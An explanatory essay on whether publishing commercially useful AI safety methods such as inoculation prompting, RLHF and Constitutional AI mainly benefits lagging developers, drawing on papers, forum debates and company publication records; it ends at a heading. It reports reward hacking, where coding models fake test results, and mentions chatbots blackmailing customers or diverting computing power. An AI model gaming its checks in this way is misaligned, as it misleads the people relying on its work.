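# Does publishing commercially useful AI safety methods mainly help lagging developers?

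## What is the claim, and what would have to be true for it to hold?

AI safety research looks for methods that make AI systems less likely to cause harm or to act against their developers' intentions. Universities and nonprofits generally publish the methods they find, and AI companies publish some of theirs. Some of these methods are also commercially useful. They make a model more helpful, more reliable or easier to sell, so a company would pay for them even if it cared nothing about catastrophic risk. Publishing such a method offers every AI developer a way to make its product better as well as safer. The claim examined here is that publication mainly helps developers who are behind, because the most advanced companies already have these methods or soon will. This differs from the more familiar worry that publication speeds up the most advanced companies.

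### An invented case and a real one

Suppose a nonprofit publishes a way to stop AI models from gaming their tests. One leading company has used the same method privately for a year, so it learns nothing from the paper and loses an advantage. An equally advanced rival replaces its weaker fix with the published one. A smaller developer, whose models are a year behind the two leaders', had no fix. After it adopts the method, its next coding model stops faking results, and customers trust it with more work. Because anyone can download this developer's models, everyone who builds on them gets the improvement too.

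The two leaders in this story are frontier companies, meaning developers whose best model is at or near the highest capability that exists at the time. A lagging developer's best model trails the frontier by months or more. Some lagging developers release open-weight models, whose trained parameters (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) anyone can download, run and modify. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, contrasts these with closed models, which outsiders can use only through the developer's own interface. The claim covers lagging developers whether or not they release their weights.

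The capability externality of the nonprofit's safety work is whatever its paper adds to what AI systems can do or to how fast they improve. Frontier acceleration is the part of that externality that speeds up progress at frontier companies. Diffusion is the spread of a method from those who have it to developers who don't.

Test-gaming is a by-product of post-training, the stage that turns a model trained to predict text into a usable assistant or agent. In one well-known post-training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare the model's outputs and mark the better one, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the developer trains the first model to produce outputs that the second scores highly. Researchers intended RLHF as a safety method, but it also proved commercially useful. Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), in *Safeguarding the safeguards*,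 point out that it can improve a model's summaries and can also make the model more likely to decline harmful requests. OpenAI applied RLHF to GPT-4 in two rounds, first for helpfulness and then for harmlessness. A tester who used the model between the rounds found that it tried to fulfil any request, however heinous.

Developers now also train models with reinforcement learning against automatic checks, such as tests that code has to pass. According to *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), major model families began to make this part of their default training with DeepSeek-R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. A model trained this way may learn to pass the check without doing the task, for example by writing a function that just returns the one answer that passes the test. Researchers call this reward hacking. Developers have reason to fix it whatever their view of catastrophic risk, because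 customers do not want software that works only on the test.

Inoculation prompting, a real method for reducing reward hacking, is close to the invented case. The developer keeps the flawed training examples but adds an instruction to each one that asks for the bad behaviour. The model learns to cheat when told to, and cheats much less once the instruction is removed. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained a small open-weight model, Qwen-2-7B, on coding answers that all cheated. With two of the four instructions they tried, the model was better after training than before. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), most of whom worked with the nonprofit Center on Long-Term Risk, described the same method that month in another paper titled *Inoculation Prompting*. Their instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced the broad misbehaviour that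 models otherwise learn from narrow bad examples, such as insecure code.

Anthropic, a frontier company, does use the method. Its February 2026 risk report on the model Claude Opus 4.6 lists the method among the measures against reward hacking in Anthropic's highest-risk training settings. So the real case has a nonprofit, a useful method and a frontier company that uses it, but Anthropic had not kept the method private, since some of its staff co-wrote the paper by Wichers and colleagues.

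*Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) notes that the method gives only partial protection against reward hacking in reinforcement learning, and that any user can bring the bad behaviour back by typing something like the original instruction. A lagging developer that copies the method therefore gets a real but limited benefit.

### Where the idea comes from

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom assessed different kinds of openness separately. He thought openness about an AI project's values, goals and governance seemed generally welcome. He saw mixed effects from openness about capabilities and expected progress, which helps society prepare but may also intensify competition.

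Bostrom worried more about openness in science and source code. Developers that share the same algorithms differ only in computing power and data, so the race between them tightens, and a leader with close pursuers cannot pause without risking being overtaken. Bostrom imagines a control mechanism that takes six months to build and test after the rest of the system works. A leader with less than a six-month lead must skip it or risk falling behind somebody less careful. The leader faces the same choice over a safety measure that makes the system slower or weaker. Bostrom thought early openness would do little harm if advanced AI is still far off, because whatever a developer releases today will have spread by then anyway.

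Openness about safety techniques seemed "unambiguously good" to Bostrom, provided that it did not spill over too much into other kinds of openness. Commercially useful safety methods make that condition harder to meet. For example, a paper on how to stop reward hacking also shows how to train a better coding model.

Bostrom also judged that openness would speed up AI development only modestly, and that closer competition was the more important effect. The claim ranks the two effects in the same order. He thought safety work would be relatively open in any case, but the claim assumes that the commercially useful part would not be.

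The commercial half of the argument comes from Guest and colleagues, who were advising governments and foundations that fund alignment, the work of making AI systems act as their developers intend. They argued that companies already have strong reasons to make their systems useful, so public money for alignment work that mainly adds usefulness may only replace what companies would have done themselves. They advised funders to look for the highest ratio of risk reduction to added usefulness, mainly because companies are more likely to neglect such work. They also list four ways alignment work could backfire, which matter for whether diffusion is good or bad. The claim about lagging developers extends their argument about public money. If a frontier company would have done the work in-house and kept it secret, the published version is new only to those outside that company.

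*On closed-door AI safety research*, a 2025 LessWrong post, suggests that decision-makers at frontier companies may be reluctant to share safety work that makes models more useful, such as interventions that reliably reduce reward hacking. It adds that immediate publication would let less safety-conscious companies catch up with stricter regulation sooner. The post presents this as a company's motive for secrecy, not as a reason for anyone else to keep quiet, and says the world is safer if every developer can use the same techniques. So people can accept most of the claim and still disagree completely about what researchers should do.

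Other forum discussions distinguished between the frontier and everyone else. One commenter granted that releasing the weights of a non-frontier model does not advance the frontier, but thought it might well be an "open-source capabilities advance", which can be bad in its own ways. If only safeguards and controlled access keep frontier models from doing grave harm, it matters a good deal when models without those restraints catch up. Another commenter objected that published improvements benefit the leaders just as much as their open-source competitors. This is true of any improvement the leaders do not already have, and much of the dispute is about how often they already have the improvements that get published.

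### Four premises

For publication to help mainly lagging developers, four things have to be true.

1. The method has commercial value. Without it, a developer that is indifferent to catastrophic risk has no reason to bother. The question that tests this is whether lagging developers have used published safety methods.
2. Frontier companies already hold the method or soon will. If they do not, the paper speeds them up as well, and the question to ask is whether publishing such a method moves the frontier.
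3. Frontier companies do not share it. Here the test is whether they keep commercially useful safety methods to themselves.
4. Lagging developers can use the published version and would otherwise have waited for it. The record of adoption shows whether they can use it. Whether they would have waited depends on how much publication adds to the other ways in which they catch up.

Whether the result is good or bad for safety is a separate matter, and all four premises could be true with either answer.

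The premise about commercial value limits which safety methods the claim covers. In a comment under *On closed-door AI safety research*, a reader wrote that as a customer they would not care at all about the likelihood of catastrophic risks from a vendor, since such risks fall on humanity whichever vendor one chooses. Customers pay for protection against everyday failures. The post's author replied that everyday failures and catastrophic risks are hard to separate. A model that diverts computing power to unauthorised tasks costs its owner money, and it may also be a sign of something much worse. A method that prevents this has commercial value, but one that matters only in a catastrophe no customer has ever met probably does not, so the claim would not apply to publishing it.

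The claim also weakens for different reasons depending on which premise is false. If frontier companies lack the method, publishing it helps them as well as lagging developers, so it is doubtful that lagging developers are the main beneficiaries. If frontier companies have the method and share it, as Anthropic did with inoculation prompting, a nonprofit's paper on the same method changes little for anyone.

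The more commercially valuable a method is, the harder lagging developers will look for it, and the sooner they will find it without help. A method that is quick to copy may also be quick to invent. According to a commenter on *Seth Herd's Shortform*, a thread on the Alignment Forum, the AI safety company Conjecture kept the idea of chain-of-thought prompting (asking a model to reason step by step before it answers) private for a month or two, and meanwhile several other people came up with it independently. The claim is strongest for methods that are valuable and easy to copy but hard to think of, and it's not obvious how many safety methods are like that.

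### A measure of who gains

The formula below comes from no published source. It is a device for keeping the premises apart, introduced here for that purpose. For one developer and one method,

$$\text{gain} = v \times \max\bigl(0,\ t_{\text{alone}} - (t_{\text{pub}} + a)\bigr)$$

Suppose a method is published at $t_{\text{pub}}$, a developer then needs time $a$ to adopt it, and the developer would otherwise have had it at $t_{\text{alone}}$. Publication gives the developer the method $\max(0, t_{\text{alone}} - (t_{\text{pub}} + a))$ months early. Multiplying this by $v$, the months of progress gained for each month of having the method early, gives the counterfactual effect of publication, which is how much more progress the developer makes than it would have made without publication. The gain is zero if the developer already has the method, or would have found it while still adopting the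 published version.

Bostrom already had the idea behind $a$, which is that copying takes time and effort, so the originator of an idea can hold an effective monopoly for a while even when anyone is free to use it. For inoculation prompting, the delay looks short. *Countdown-Code* (2026), which came out about five months after the original papers, reports a test of the method on two open-weight Qwen models, using a single added sentence. The models exploited a loophole nearly every time while the sentence was in place during training, and almost never once it was removed. These were small models, though, and a company that has to fit a new method into a full training run and check that nothing else breaks presumably needs longer.

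$t_{\text{alone}}$ is the hardest quantity to estimate because a method can reach a developer by many routes. The developer's own researchers may find it, or a new employee may bring it. A developer can also get much of the effect without the method through distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs to copy its behaviour without knowing how that behaviour was produced. Geography may matter as well. *On closed-door AI safety research* reports a former OpenAI employee's view that breakthroughs tend to spread informally, but adds that this kind of talk probably doesn't reach developers in China. If that is right, a lagging developer on another continent has a later $t_{\text{alone}}$ than a nearby rival, as the claim requires.

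Other papers are among the routes by which developers can learn a method, so the effect of publishing one paper differs from the effect of the method becoming public. Two groups described inoculation prompting in October 2025. If either had withheld its paper, developers would have read the other, so $t_{\text{alone}}$ would have been that same month and the gain about zero. If neither group nor Anthropic had disclosed the method, the wait might have been much longer. A researcher deciding about a single paper needs the first comparison, while a funder or field deciding on a policy needs the second.

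The formula applies to one developer at a time, so it also doesn't treat "the frontier" as a single actor. The frontier is several companies, and one may lack a method that another has. In the invented case, the rival with the weaker fix gained something, and its $v$ was the difference between the two fixes. Developers also need not have the same $v$. A company that does far more reinforcement learning than its pursuers may have more reward hacking to remove, and so may gain more from each month that it has the method early.

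Measured in months of progress, the claim is that lagging developers gain more in total than frontier companies do. Simply adding up the months can mislead, because they have different effects. A month gained by the most advanced developer raises the highest capability that exists, while a month gained by a lagging developer narrows the gap without raising that maximum. Bostrom thought a careful developer might need that lead to stop and fix something.

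## Do frontier companies keep commercially useful safety methods to themselves?

When a nonprofit publishes a safety method that a frontier company already has, lagging developers gain little if the company was about to publish it anyway. Frontier companies keep some safety work private, and Google DeepMind reportedly has a policy of delaying certain papers. But these companies have also published some of the most commercially useful safety methods. They are much less likely to publish the details another developer would need to get the same result.

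### Reasons to withhold and reasons to publish

The most obvious reason for secrecy is that safety and reliability help to sell models, especially to corporate customers, as *On closed-door AI safety research* points out. A company that publishes how it achieves them gives up an advantage over its competitors. A rival may also take the part of a method that makes a model more capable and ignore the part that makes it safer. Companies also have a motive to withhold methods that prepare them for stricter regulation, since a company that complies before its competitors do can win their customers.

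The post also describes two motives for hiding safety research. A company might hide a safety technique that is too expensive to use, because critics would ask why the company wasn't using it. It might also hide evidence of a problem it can't solve. Either motive could keep important research from the public, but they usually don't apply to a method that improves the product, because the company can afford to use it and wouldn't be embarrassed by it.

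The post cites self-driving cars as a precedent. Sandhaus and colleagues interviewed people in that industry about why companies rarely share crash data, and found that the interviewees saw safety knowledge as a private competitive edge. One called the data "the new gold". The comparison is loose, because crash data takes years of driving to collect, while a training method may take only a paragraph to describe. Self-driving car companies also have to show that their cars are safe before they can sell rides, so safety knowledge is probably worth more to them than to a company that sells a chatbot.

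Companies also have a reason to publish, because researchers like to work where they can. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, expected impressive work on mechanistic interpretability to help companies hire technical staff. This research tries to translate a model's internal numbers into concepts people can understand. Tighter publication rules may have hurt DeepMind's hiring, but the evidence is weak. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, reported the data firm Zeki's count of research and advanced-engineering hires in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. DeepMind made 49% of these hires in 2022–23, but only 18.6% three years later. Zeki's founder said that DeepMind's troubles coincided with the tighter rules. They also coincided with large cash offers from rivals and the chance to get shares in OpenAI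 and Anthropic before those companies went public, both of which staff mentioned to Nolan.

A company may also want its rivals to be safe, for selfish reasons. According to one argument on LessWrong, when a rival's chatbot can't solve a customer's problem, a company can win the customer over by showing that its own can. But if the rival's chatbot blackmails a customer, the company can't easily show that its own never would, because such failures are rare, and the customer may give up on AI altogether. On this view, companies should share safety research and keep capability research to themselves. Someone objected that safety research mainly improves a model's judgement about which requests to refuse, which customers can very easily compare across products. Someone replied that this description of safety research was about a year out of date.

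Whether a company has a commercial reason to share a safety method depends on how often the failure it fixes happens. If customers meet the failure every week, the company that fixes it gains an advantage over its rivals and has reason to keep the fix to itself. Sharing makes commercial sense when the failure is rare but disastrous, because an accident at any company hurts all of them. Commercially useful safety methods mostly deal with frequent failures, such as coding models that cheat on tests, so companies have the least commercial reason to share them.

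### What current and former staff report

Calvin French-Owen worked at OpenAI for just over a year, longer than about 70% of its staff, because the company had grown so fast (Willison, 2025, *Reflections on OpenAI*). In an account published in July 2025, French-Owen reported more safety work there than outsiders might guess. Most of it concerned practical risks such as hate speech, self-harm and prompt injection (instructions hidden in a text that hijack the model reading it). Most of it was also unpublished, and French-Owen thought OpenAI "really should do more to get it out there".

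Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, seemed to disagree. Gao wrote that "most of the x-risk relevant research done at openai is published", where x-risk means existential risk. But Gao also said that the unpublished work was usually on practical risks, which are the ones customers notice. The two accounts are compatible, and if both are right, the safety research that OpenAI leaves unpublished is mostly the kind with commercial value.

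Neither account shows that OpenAI was guarding secrets. Gao's explanation was that the company rewards people more for putting a safety measure into a product than for writing a paper about it. *On closed-door AI safety research* expresses confidence that frontier companies keep some safety research internal, but much less certainty about why, and suggests that harmless reasons probably explain most of it. Writing a good paper takes weeks that a busy team may not have. Much useful safety work also consists of small engineering improvements to known methods, which researchers may not think worth a paper even if they add up.

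OpenAI's later behaviour gives this explanation some support. In December 2025 it opened a blog for alignment research that was too early, too narrow or too fast-moving for a full paper. The opening post, *Hello World*, promised to share work that would otherwise have stayed unpublished. *Announcing*, a forum post by a member of the alignment team, explained that a lot of research had no place to be published because it was often too short or informal for the company's main blog. If OpenAI had been withholding this research for commercial reasons, opening a new blog would not have led it to publish. OpenAI's *Alignment Research Blog* is still running, and a recent post describes LASER, a method for finding the conversations most worth checking when the company tests a model's safety. However, the blog doesn't show what OpenAI still withholds, so the commercially sensitive work might be as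 private as before.

A method may be missing from the public record because a company kept it secret or because nobody had time to write it up. The reason makes no difference to a lagging developer, but it helps predict whether the method will be published later. If publishing took less work, methods held back for lack of time could be published, whereas companies will probably guard commercially useful methods more closely as those methods become more valuable.

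Other former OpenAI staff reported obstruction. Steven Adler met resistance on several projects when publishing research that drew attention to existential risk. A former policy researcher said that approval had come to require more and more steps, and that it was much harder to publish a problem without a solution. These accounts are about warnings of danger, which a company can suppress to protect its image while still being willing to share its methods. They are serious, but they are weak evidence about whether OpenAI hides fixes for reward hacking.

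Accounts from Anthropic suggest it is more open. In late 2023 a prominent member of its technical staff told the post's author that the company had a policy of publishing safety research even when this hurt it commercially, although it did not publish everything. In 2025 a lead researcher similarly said that researchers were "generally very free to publish things", but that teams weighed how useful a paper would be against the effort of writing it. Both people spoke anonymously about their own employer, so their accounts are weak evidence on their own, but Anthropic's published record, which includes inoculation prompting, makes them more credible.

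Anthropic also has rules about what it may leave out of its public risk reports. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a report on a highly capable model needs an outside reviewer if it omits information that a reasonable external safety researcher would consider important for judging the overall risk. The reviewer sees a nearly complete version and comments on whether the omissions were justified. So Anthropic expects to keep some safety-relevant information from the public.

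### DeepMind's embargo

The clearest evidence of deliberate withholding concerns Google DeepMind. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that the company had tightened its internal review of papers and imposed a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Researchers had to persuade several staff members before they could publish. The newspaper's sources were seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Nolan writes that the rules made it harder to publish work that might reveal commercially valuable techniques or expose weaknesses in DeepMind's products. DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing research and was updating its policies to preserve its teams' ability to contribute.

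Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, has since confirmed the general direction. He said in a January 2026 interview that because of commercial pressure some things "can't be shared quite as openly anymore", which he called a shame but understandable. Albergotti (2026), who reported the interview in *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*, took it as a sign that companies were now keeping research private that they might once have shared. Hassabis was talking about AI research in general, but the reported embargo applies to strategically valuable papers on any subject, so it would presumably cover a method that makes the company's Gemini models more reliable.

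When a frontier company delays a paper by six months, an outside paper can make the method public at most six months sooner. The outside paper might bring the method forward by years if the company would never have published it. Suppose that DeepMind finds a method in January and publishes it in July. If a nonprofit publishes the same method in March, a lagging developer can start copying it four months sooner, but a nonprofit paper in August wouldn't give the developer any head start.

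Secrets also leak between companies, but unevenly. People at top AI companies tended to tell Albergotti that secrecy doesn't affect progress, because staff move between companies so quickly that the research might as well be public. According to Zeki's data, 25% of the researchers and advanced engineers who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026 went to Anthropic and 14% went to OpenAI. If they take what they know with them, much of it reaches other frontier companies first. That would leave lagging developers relatively more dependent on published papers, as the claim supposes.

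### What paper counts can and can't show

Delaney and colleagues made the most detailed count of what frontier companies publish on safety. They collected papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published from January 2022 to July 2024, using the companies' websites and a search for preprints whose first author worked at one of the three. They kept the 80 papers relevant to building AI systems that are unlikely to cause large-scale harm through misuse or accident, and assigned each to the one category that fitted it best.

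| Category | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | 31 | 39% |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 19 | 24% |
| Robustness (good behaviour on unusual or hostile inputs) | 10 | 13% |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | 11% |
| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 | 4% |
| Honest AI | 3 | 4% |
| Safety by design | 2 | 3% |
| Unlearning (removing dangerous abilities) | 2 | 3% |
| Model organisms (deliberately misbehaving models for study) | 1 | 1% |
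| Multi-agent safety | 0 | 0% |
| Controlling untrusted AIs | 0 | 0% |

These numbers do not fit a simple pattern in which companies publish useless safety work and hide the rest. Under that pattern, the largest category should have been small, because it includes RLHF and its descendants, which are among the most commercially useful safety methods found so far. Delaney and colleagues said that the biggest benefit of techniques like RLHF is a model that is much more helpful to its users. The two categories with no papers, multi-agent safety and control, were not yet standard parts of commercial products.

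The numbers are compatible with a more careful version of that story, however, because they cover only what the companies published, and nobody outside knows how much research they did. The 31 papers on human feedback could be nearly all of 35 completed projects or a tenth of 310. A subject that attracts a lot of investment could easily have both the most published work and the most unpublished work. Delaney and colleagues regarded the missing work as a potentially significant limitation. They thought robustness research was especially likely to stay unpublished, since attackers could use it to get around a company's defences.

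The human feedback category is also broad. It ranges from RLHF, which companies can use immediately, to debate, a proposal in which two AI systems criticise each other's arguments so that a human judge can decide questions that would otherwise be too hard. Delaney and colleagues considered debate too early in its development to help with current products. The 39% therefore includes an unknown number of papers that would not have been useful to product teams in 2024.

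In a forum debate about whether one project or several should build the most advanced AI, one participant doubted that companies would ever give their competitors a solution to the alignment problem. The participant said they had so far shared little safety research relevant to products, and had mostly published work without direct applications, such as interpretability, model organisms and methods for supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. The participant thought these supervision methods came closest to being useful in products. Somebody in another discussion thought they were useful enough for capabilities that companies would probably prefer to keep them private. The 2024 count suggests that the complaint is exaggerated, because some of the human-feedback papers clearly described methods for products. But the participant could still be right that most of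 the published work had no direct applications.

The figures from Delaney and colleagues are dated, since they stop nine months before the news of DeepMind's embargo. A somewhat later count, *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025), covers generative AI papers from January 2020 to March 2025 by five companies (the same three plus Meta and Microsoft) and six American universities. Under its much wider definition of safety, which includes reliability and bias, 383 of the companies' 2,157 papers (about 18%) were on safety, compared with 795 of the universities' 6,104 (about 13%).

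Strauss and colleagues also found some evidence that published AI research declined between 2023 and 2024, with a particularly steep fall at Google DeepMind. They say DeepMind may have been holding papers back for competitive reasons, but add that it was also changing from a pure research laboratory into one with a product. The fall was in generative AI research as a whole, so it can't show that DeepMind withheld safety methods.

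Only four papers in their database dealt with moderation and filtering, the systems that screen what users ask and what models answer. These safety measures are widely used and have obvious commercial value, yet the companies that run them have written almost nothing about how they do it. This is roughly the pattern French-Owen described at OpenAI. The companies may want to keep their methods from competitors, but they may also want to avoid helping people get past the filters.

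Both counts could be off by a fair amount. Delaney and colleagues had to correct their first version because faulty code had left out relevant papers. Strauss and colleagues' database had an incomplete record of OpenAI's 2022 paper on training models to follow instructions with RLHF. That paper has about 13,000 citations and is probably the best example of a frontier company publishing a commercially useful safety method.

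### Useful methods that companies gave away

Anthropic's publication of Constitutional AI is another strong counterexample. In this method, a model does much of the judging that humans do in RLHF. The developer writes a list of principles, the constitution, and a model criticises and rewrites its own answers to fit them. The developer trains the model on the rewritten answers. A model then compares pairs of new answers against the principles, and its choices replace human judgements about which answer is less harmful. The method saves money and makes the model safer, so any developer would want it, and other developers later adopted it.

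The two best examples of frontier companies publishing commercially useful safety methods both date from 2022. OpenAI published its paper on following instructions before it released ChatGPT, and Anthropic published Constitutional AI in December, a few months before it released its Claude models to the public. Neither company had a popular chatbot to protect when it published, so each had far less to lose from openness than it would today.

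Inoculation prompting is a better test because it is recent. In the forum discussion that followed French-Owen's account in 2025, one person suggested that a company would probably want to keep from its competitors a safety method that stops models from reward hacking on the tests that check their code. Within months, Wichers and colleagues, some of them Anthropic staff, published inoculation prompting, which is such a method. One case can't establish a general practice, but Anthropic let its staff publish a method that helps with a problem customers complain about.

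Companies have also published documents that describe how their models should behave. The Future of Life Institute credits Anthropic with leading the industry in openness about its model specifications and its system prompts, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, and Meta has promised a specification for each of its frontier systems. Anthropic's constitution for Claude and OpenAI's Model Spec carry Creative Commons licences that let anyone reuse them, so a lagging developer could copy either one. It would then know in detail what a frontier company wants its model to do, but would still have to find out how to train a model that does it.

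Some companies also release working tools. In October 2025, Anthropic released Petri, an open-source program that uses AI agents to probe other models for bad behaviour, and OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of models that sort content according to whatever safety policy a developer writes. The OpenAI release matters more here because content filtering is a commercial need, and Strauss and colleagues found that companies publish very little about it. A developer can run gpt-oss-safeguard without knowing how OpenAI filters its own products.

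None of this shows how open lagging developers are in return. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute graded nine companies on information sharing and gave Anthropic a B+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a B-, and DeepSeek and the French company Mistral a D-. The grades cover topics such as system prompts, incident reports and political lobbying, so they don't show which companies publish training methods. DeepSeek and Mistral have both released the weights of their models, which the grades also don't measure.

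### The idea and the working recipe

Whether a company has shared a method depends on whether sharing means publishing the idea or the full working recipe. The idea is what to do and why it should work. The recipe includes everything else needed to get the result, such as the training data, the settings, the order of the steps and the adjustments for a very large model. A company can get credit for publishing the idea alone and still keep most of its lead.

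Frontier companies use character training in post-training to give an assistant stable traits such as curiosity and open-mindedness. It serves both safety and sales, because it affects the values a model appears to have and makes the model more pleasant to talk to. Anthropic wrote publicly about its character training in 2024 and said that it built on Constitutional AI, but it did not disclose the full details, according to *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025). The paper also reports that academic researchers had barely studied the technique, and that the best openly available post-training still aimed only at the older goals of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness.

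In November 2025 Maiya and colleagues published what they describe as the first open version. Their recipe has three steps:

1. The developer writes about ten statements in the first person that describe the character, such as a willingness to tease the user gently.
2. A stronger model answers a set of prompts while playing this character, and the model in training answers the same prompts without any instructions. Training then makes the model more likely to answer in the first way than in the second.
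3. The model writes about itself and holds conversations with a copy of itself, which produces 12,000 texts. Further training on these texts fills in details of the character that the original statements left out.

Maiya and colleagues tried this on three open-weight models with eleven characters and found little or no loss of general ability on common benchmarks. The characters also held up better against attempts to break them than characters created with a system prompt alone. The team released the code, training data and trained models, so anybody with modest computing power can now repeat the whole procedure, which nobody could have done from Anthropic's description.

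It's less clear how close this recipe is to the one Anthropic uses. Maiya and colleagues had to design parts of it themselves, and their character statements differ in form from Anthropic's 2023 constitution, which told a model how to choose between answers based on their content. They also used models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, far fewer than a frontier model has. Evan Hubinger, one of the four authors, works at Anthropic, so the company evidently did not mind its staff helping with an open version. Anthropic would probably have objected if it regarded character training as a vital secret.

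Some methods are easy to use once the idea is published. Inoculation prompting amounts to adding a sentence to the training examples, so a reader of the paper has most of what they need. The wording still matters, since some of the instructions that Wichers and colleagues tried worked better than others. Methods that rely on large amounts of data are much harder to reproduce from a paper. The human judgements behind RLHF are expensive to collect, and a paper can explain the training procedure without including them. Strauss and colleagues list the data and algorithms used to shape a model's behaviour among the things that only the companies can see.

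Companies also seem to be disclosing less than before. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that the most capable systems are the least transparent, and that developers increasingly withhold training code, dataset sizes and parameter counts. The report also finds that transparency about the large models that other products are built on fell in 2025 after improving the year before. These findings concern whole models, but a company that withholds its training code also withholds the code for any safety method used in training.

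Frontier companies fairly often share the idea behind a useful safety method, but much less often share a recipe that works at their own scale. An academic paper that only restates a known idea adds little for anyone. A paper like *Open Character Training* supplies the details the companies left out, which helps developers who weren't already using the method privately. It is hard to say how long those developers would otherwise have gone without it. About 17 months passed between Anthropic's description and the open version, but a well-funded lagging developer could have worked out its own recipe in that time and, like Anthropic, kept the details to itself.

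## Does publishing such a method speed up the frontier?

If publication mainly speeds up the frontier companies, the claim about lagging developers is wrong. People have debated this in more detail for RLHF than for any other safety method, and one of RLHF's inventors took part. They mostly debated whether the research sped up AI, which is a broader question than whether publishing it did.

### From a simulated backflip to ChatGPT

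*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) presented RLHF as an answer to a safety problem. Reinforcement learning needs a reward, a score for the system to maximise, but it's hard to write a good scoring rule for a task like cleaning a table. A simple rule often allows reward hacking. The team, most of whom worked at OpenAI or DeepMind, instead learned the score from people, who compared pairs of one- or two-second clips of the system's behaviour. The second model in RLHF, called the reward model, learns to predict people's choices.

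If $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the reward model's total scores for the two clips, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first clip is

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}}$$

Two behaviors with equal scores each have a 50% predicted chance of being preferred, and a two-point lead raises that chance to about 88%. Training adjusts the scores so that these probabilities fit the human choices as closely as possible. People had to judge less than 1% of what the system did, and they taught a simulated robot to do a backflip with about an hour of their time. Christiano and colleagues cited papers from 2012 and 2014 that had already used the basic approach, and described their own contribution as making it work with modern neural networks on much harder tasks.

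Paul Christiano, the first author, later described how the work continued at OpenAI. A 2017 prototype with language models did not look promising enough to expand. Geoffrey Irving joined that year and in 2018 started a larger team, which finished its first language project in 2019. After Irving left for DeepMind, Christiano took over, and the team improved the method until it seemed ready for products.

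Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, described the resulting model, InstructGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and trained GPT-3 in three steps:

1. Contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. This is supervised training, and it used about 13,000 prompts.
2. Contractors ranked the model's own answers to about 33,000 prompts, and OpenAI trained a reward model on the rankings.
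3. The model went through reinforcement learning against the reward model on about 31,000 further prompts.

The contractors preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. For the largest InstructGPT model, the reinforcement learning took less than 2% of the computing power that OpenAI had used to train GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that investing more in the alignment of existing models was, for the time being, more cost-effective than training larger ones, at least for their customers' tasks. So OpenAI's own alignment team reported a large gain in usefulness, but RLHF also lowered scores on several standard language tests, and the team had to mix in some of the original kind of training to recover most of the loss. RLHF seems mainly to have made GPT-3's existing abilities easier to use.

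John Schulman, who led the creation of ChatGPT, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)* that the team spent most of 2022 building a chat assistant on GPT-3.5. It eventually combined the data it had collected for following instructions with the data for conversation. Schulman thought the chat format itself helped a good deal, because people had an intuitive sense of how a helpful robot should talk and so gave clearer feedback than when they judged whether a model had completed a text well.

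### Would someone else have built it?

In early 2023, soon after ChatGPT's release, Christiano defended the RLHF research in a post on the Alignment Forum. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, disagreed in the comments.

Christiano thought that RLHF had not yet mattered much to companies' revenue, and that the more it came to matter, the more certain it was that someone would have built it anyway. He expected safety researchers' accidental contributions to be a small part of total progress, because they were a small share of the people working on AI and weren't trying to speed it up. He also pointed out that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, came from ordinary language researchers at Google. He accepted that the details of a particular case could overturn this expectation.

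Habryka thought RLHF was such a case. He had argued for two years that it removed a commercial bottleneck, an obstacle that kept a capable model from becoming a successful product. Earlier chatbots had embarrassed their makers by saying offensive things, and RLHF gave developers fine control over what a model would say. Habryka also said that Anthropic was the only other company focused on capabilities that had set up its own RLHF system, and he didn't count it because many of its staff had come from OpenAI.

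DeepMind had in fact built an RLHF chatbot, Sparrow. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) described it about two months before ChatGPT came out. But Irving co-wrote the Sparrow paper, and DeepMind staff had co-written the 2017 paper, so Sparrow doesn't show that an unconnected team would have done the same. Glaese and colleagues also noted that Google's LaMDA and Meta's SeeKeR and BlenderBot 3 used no reinforcement learning. These were the companies' best-known chatbots, and both companies had had plenty of money and five years to copy the published method. This supports a narrower version of Habryka's claim, that nobody without a connection to the original researchers had built an RLHF chatbot.

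They might still have built one soon afterwards. Ouyang and colleagues list several earlier projects that used human feedback as a reward for dialogue, translation or story writing. Christiano also argued that Schulman's team would have used RLHF or something just as good, because Schulman specialised in reinforcement learning and had turned to language models after GPT-3. Schulman confirmed to Patel that he made the change then. Habryka replied that Schulman cared about safety too, and might have avoided RLHF if somebody had argued forcefully that it would speed up commercialisation. Christiano doubted this because he thought Schulman wanted to make useful things.

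It seems almost certain that someone would have built RLHF eventually. The effect of publishing it on the frontier depends on when that would have happened, and the evidence about the timing is much weaker.

### Would supervised training have worked nearly as well?

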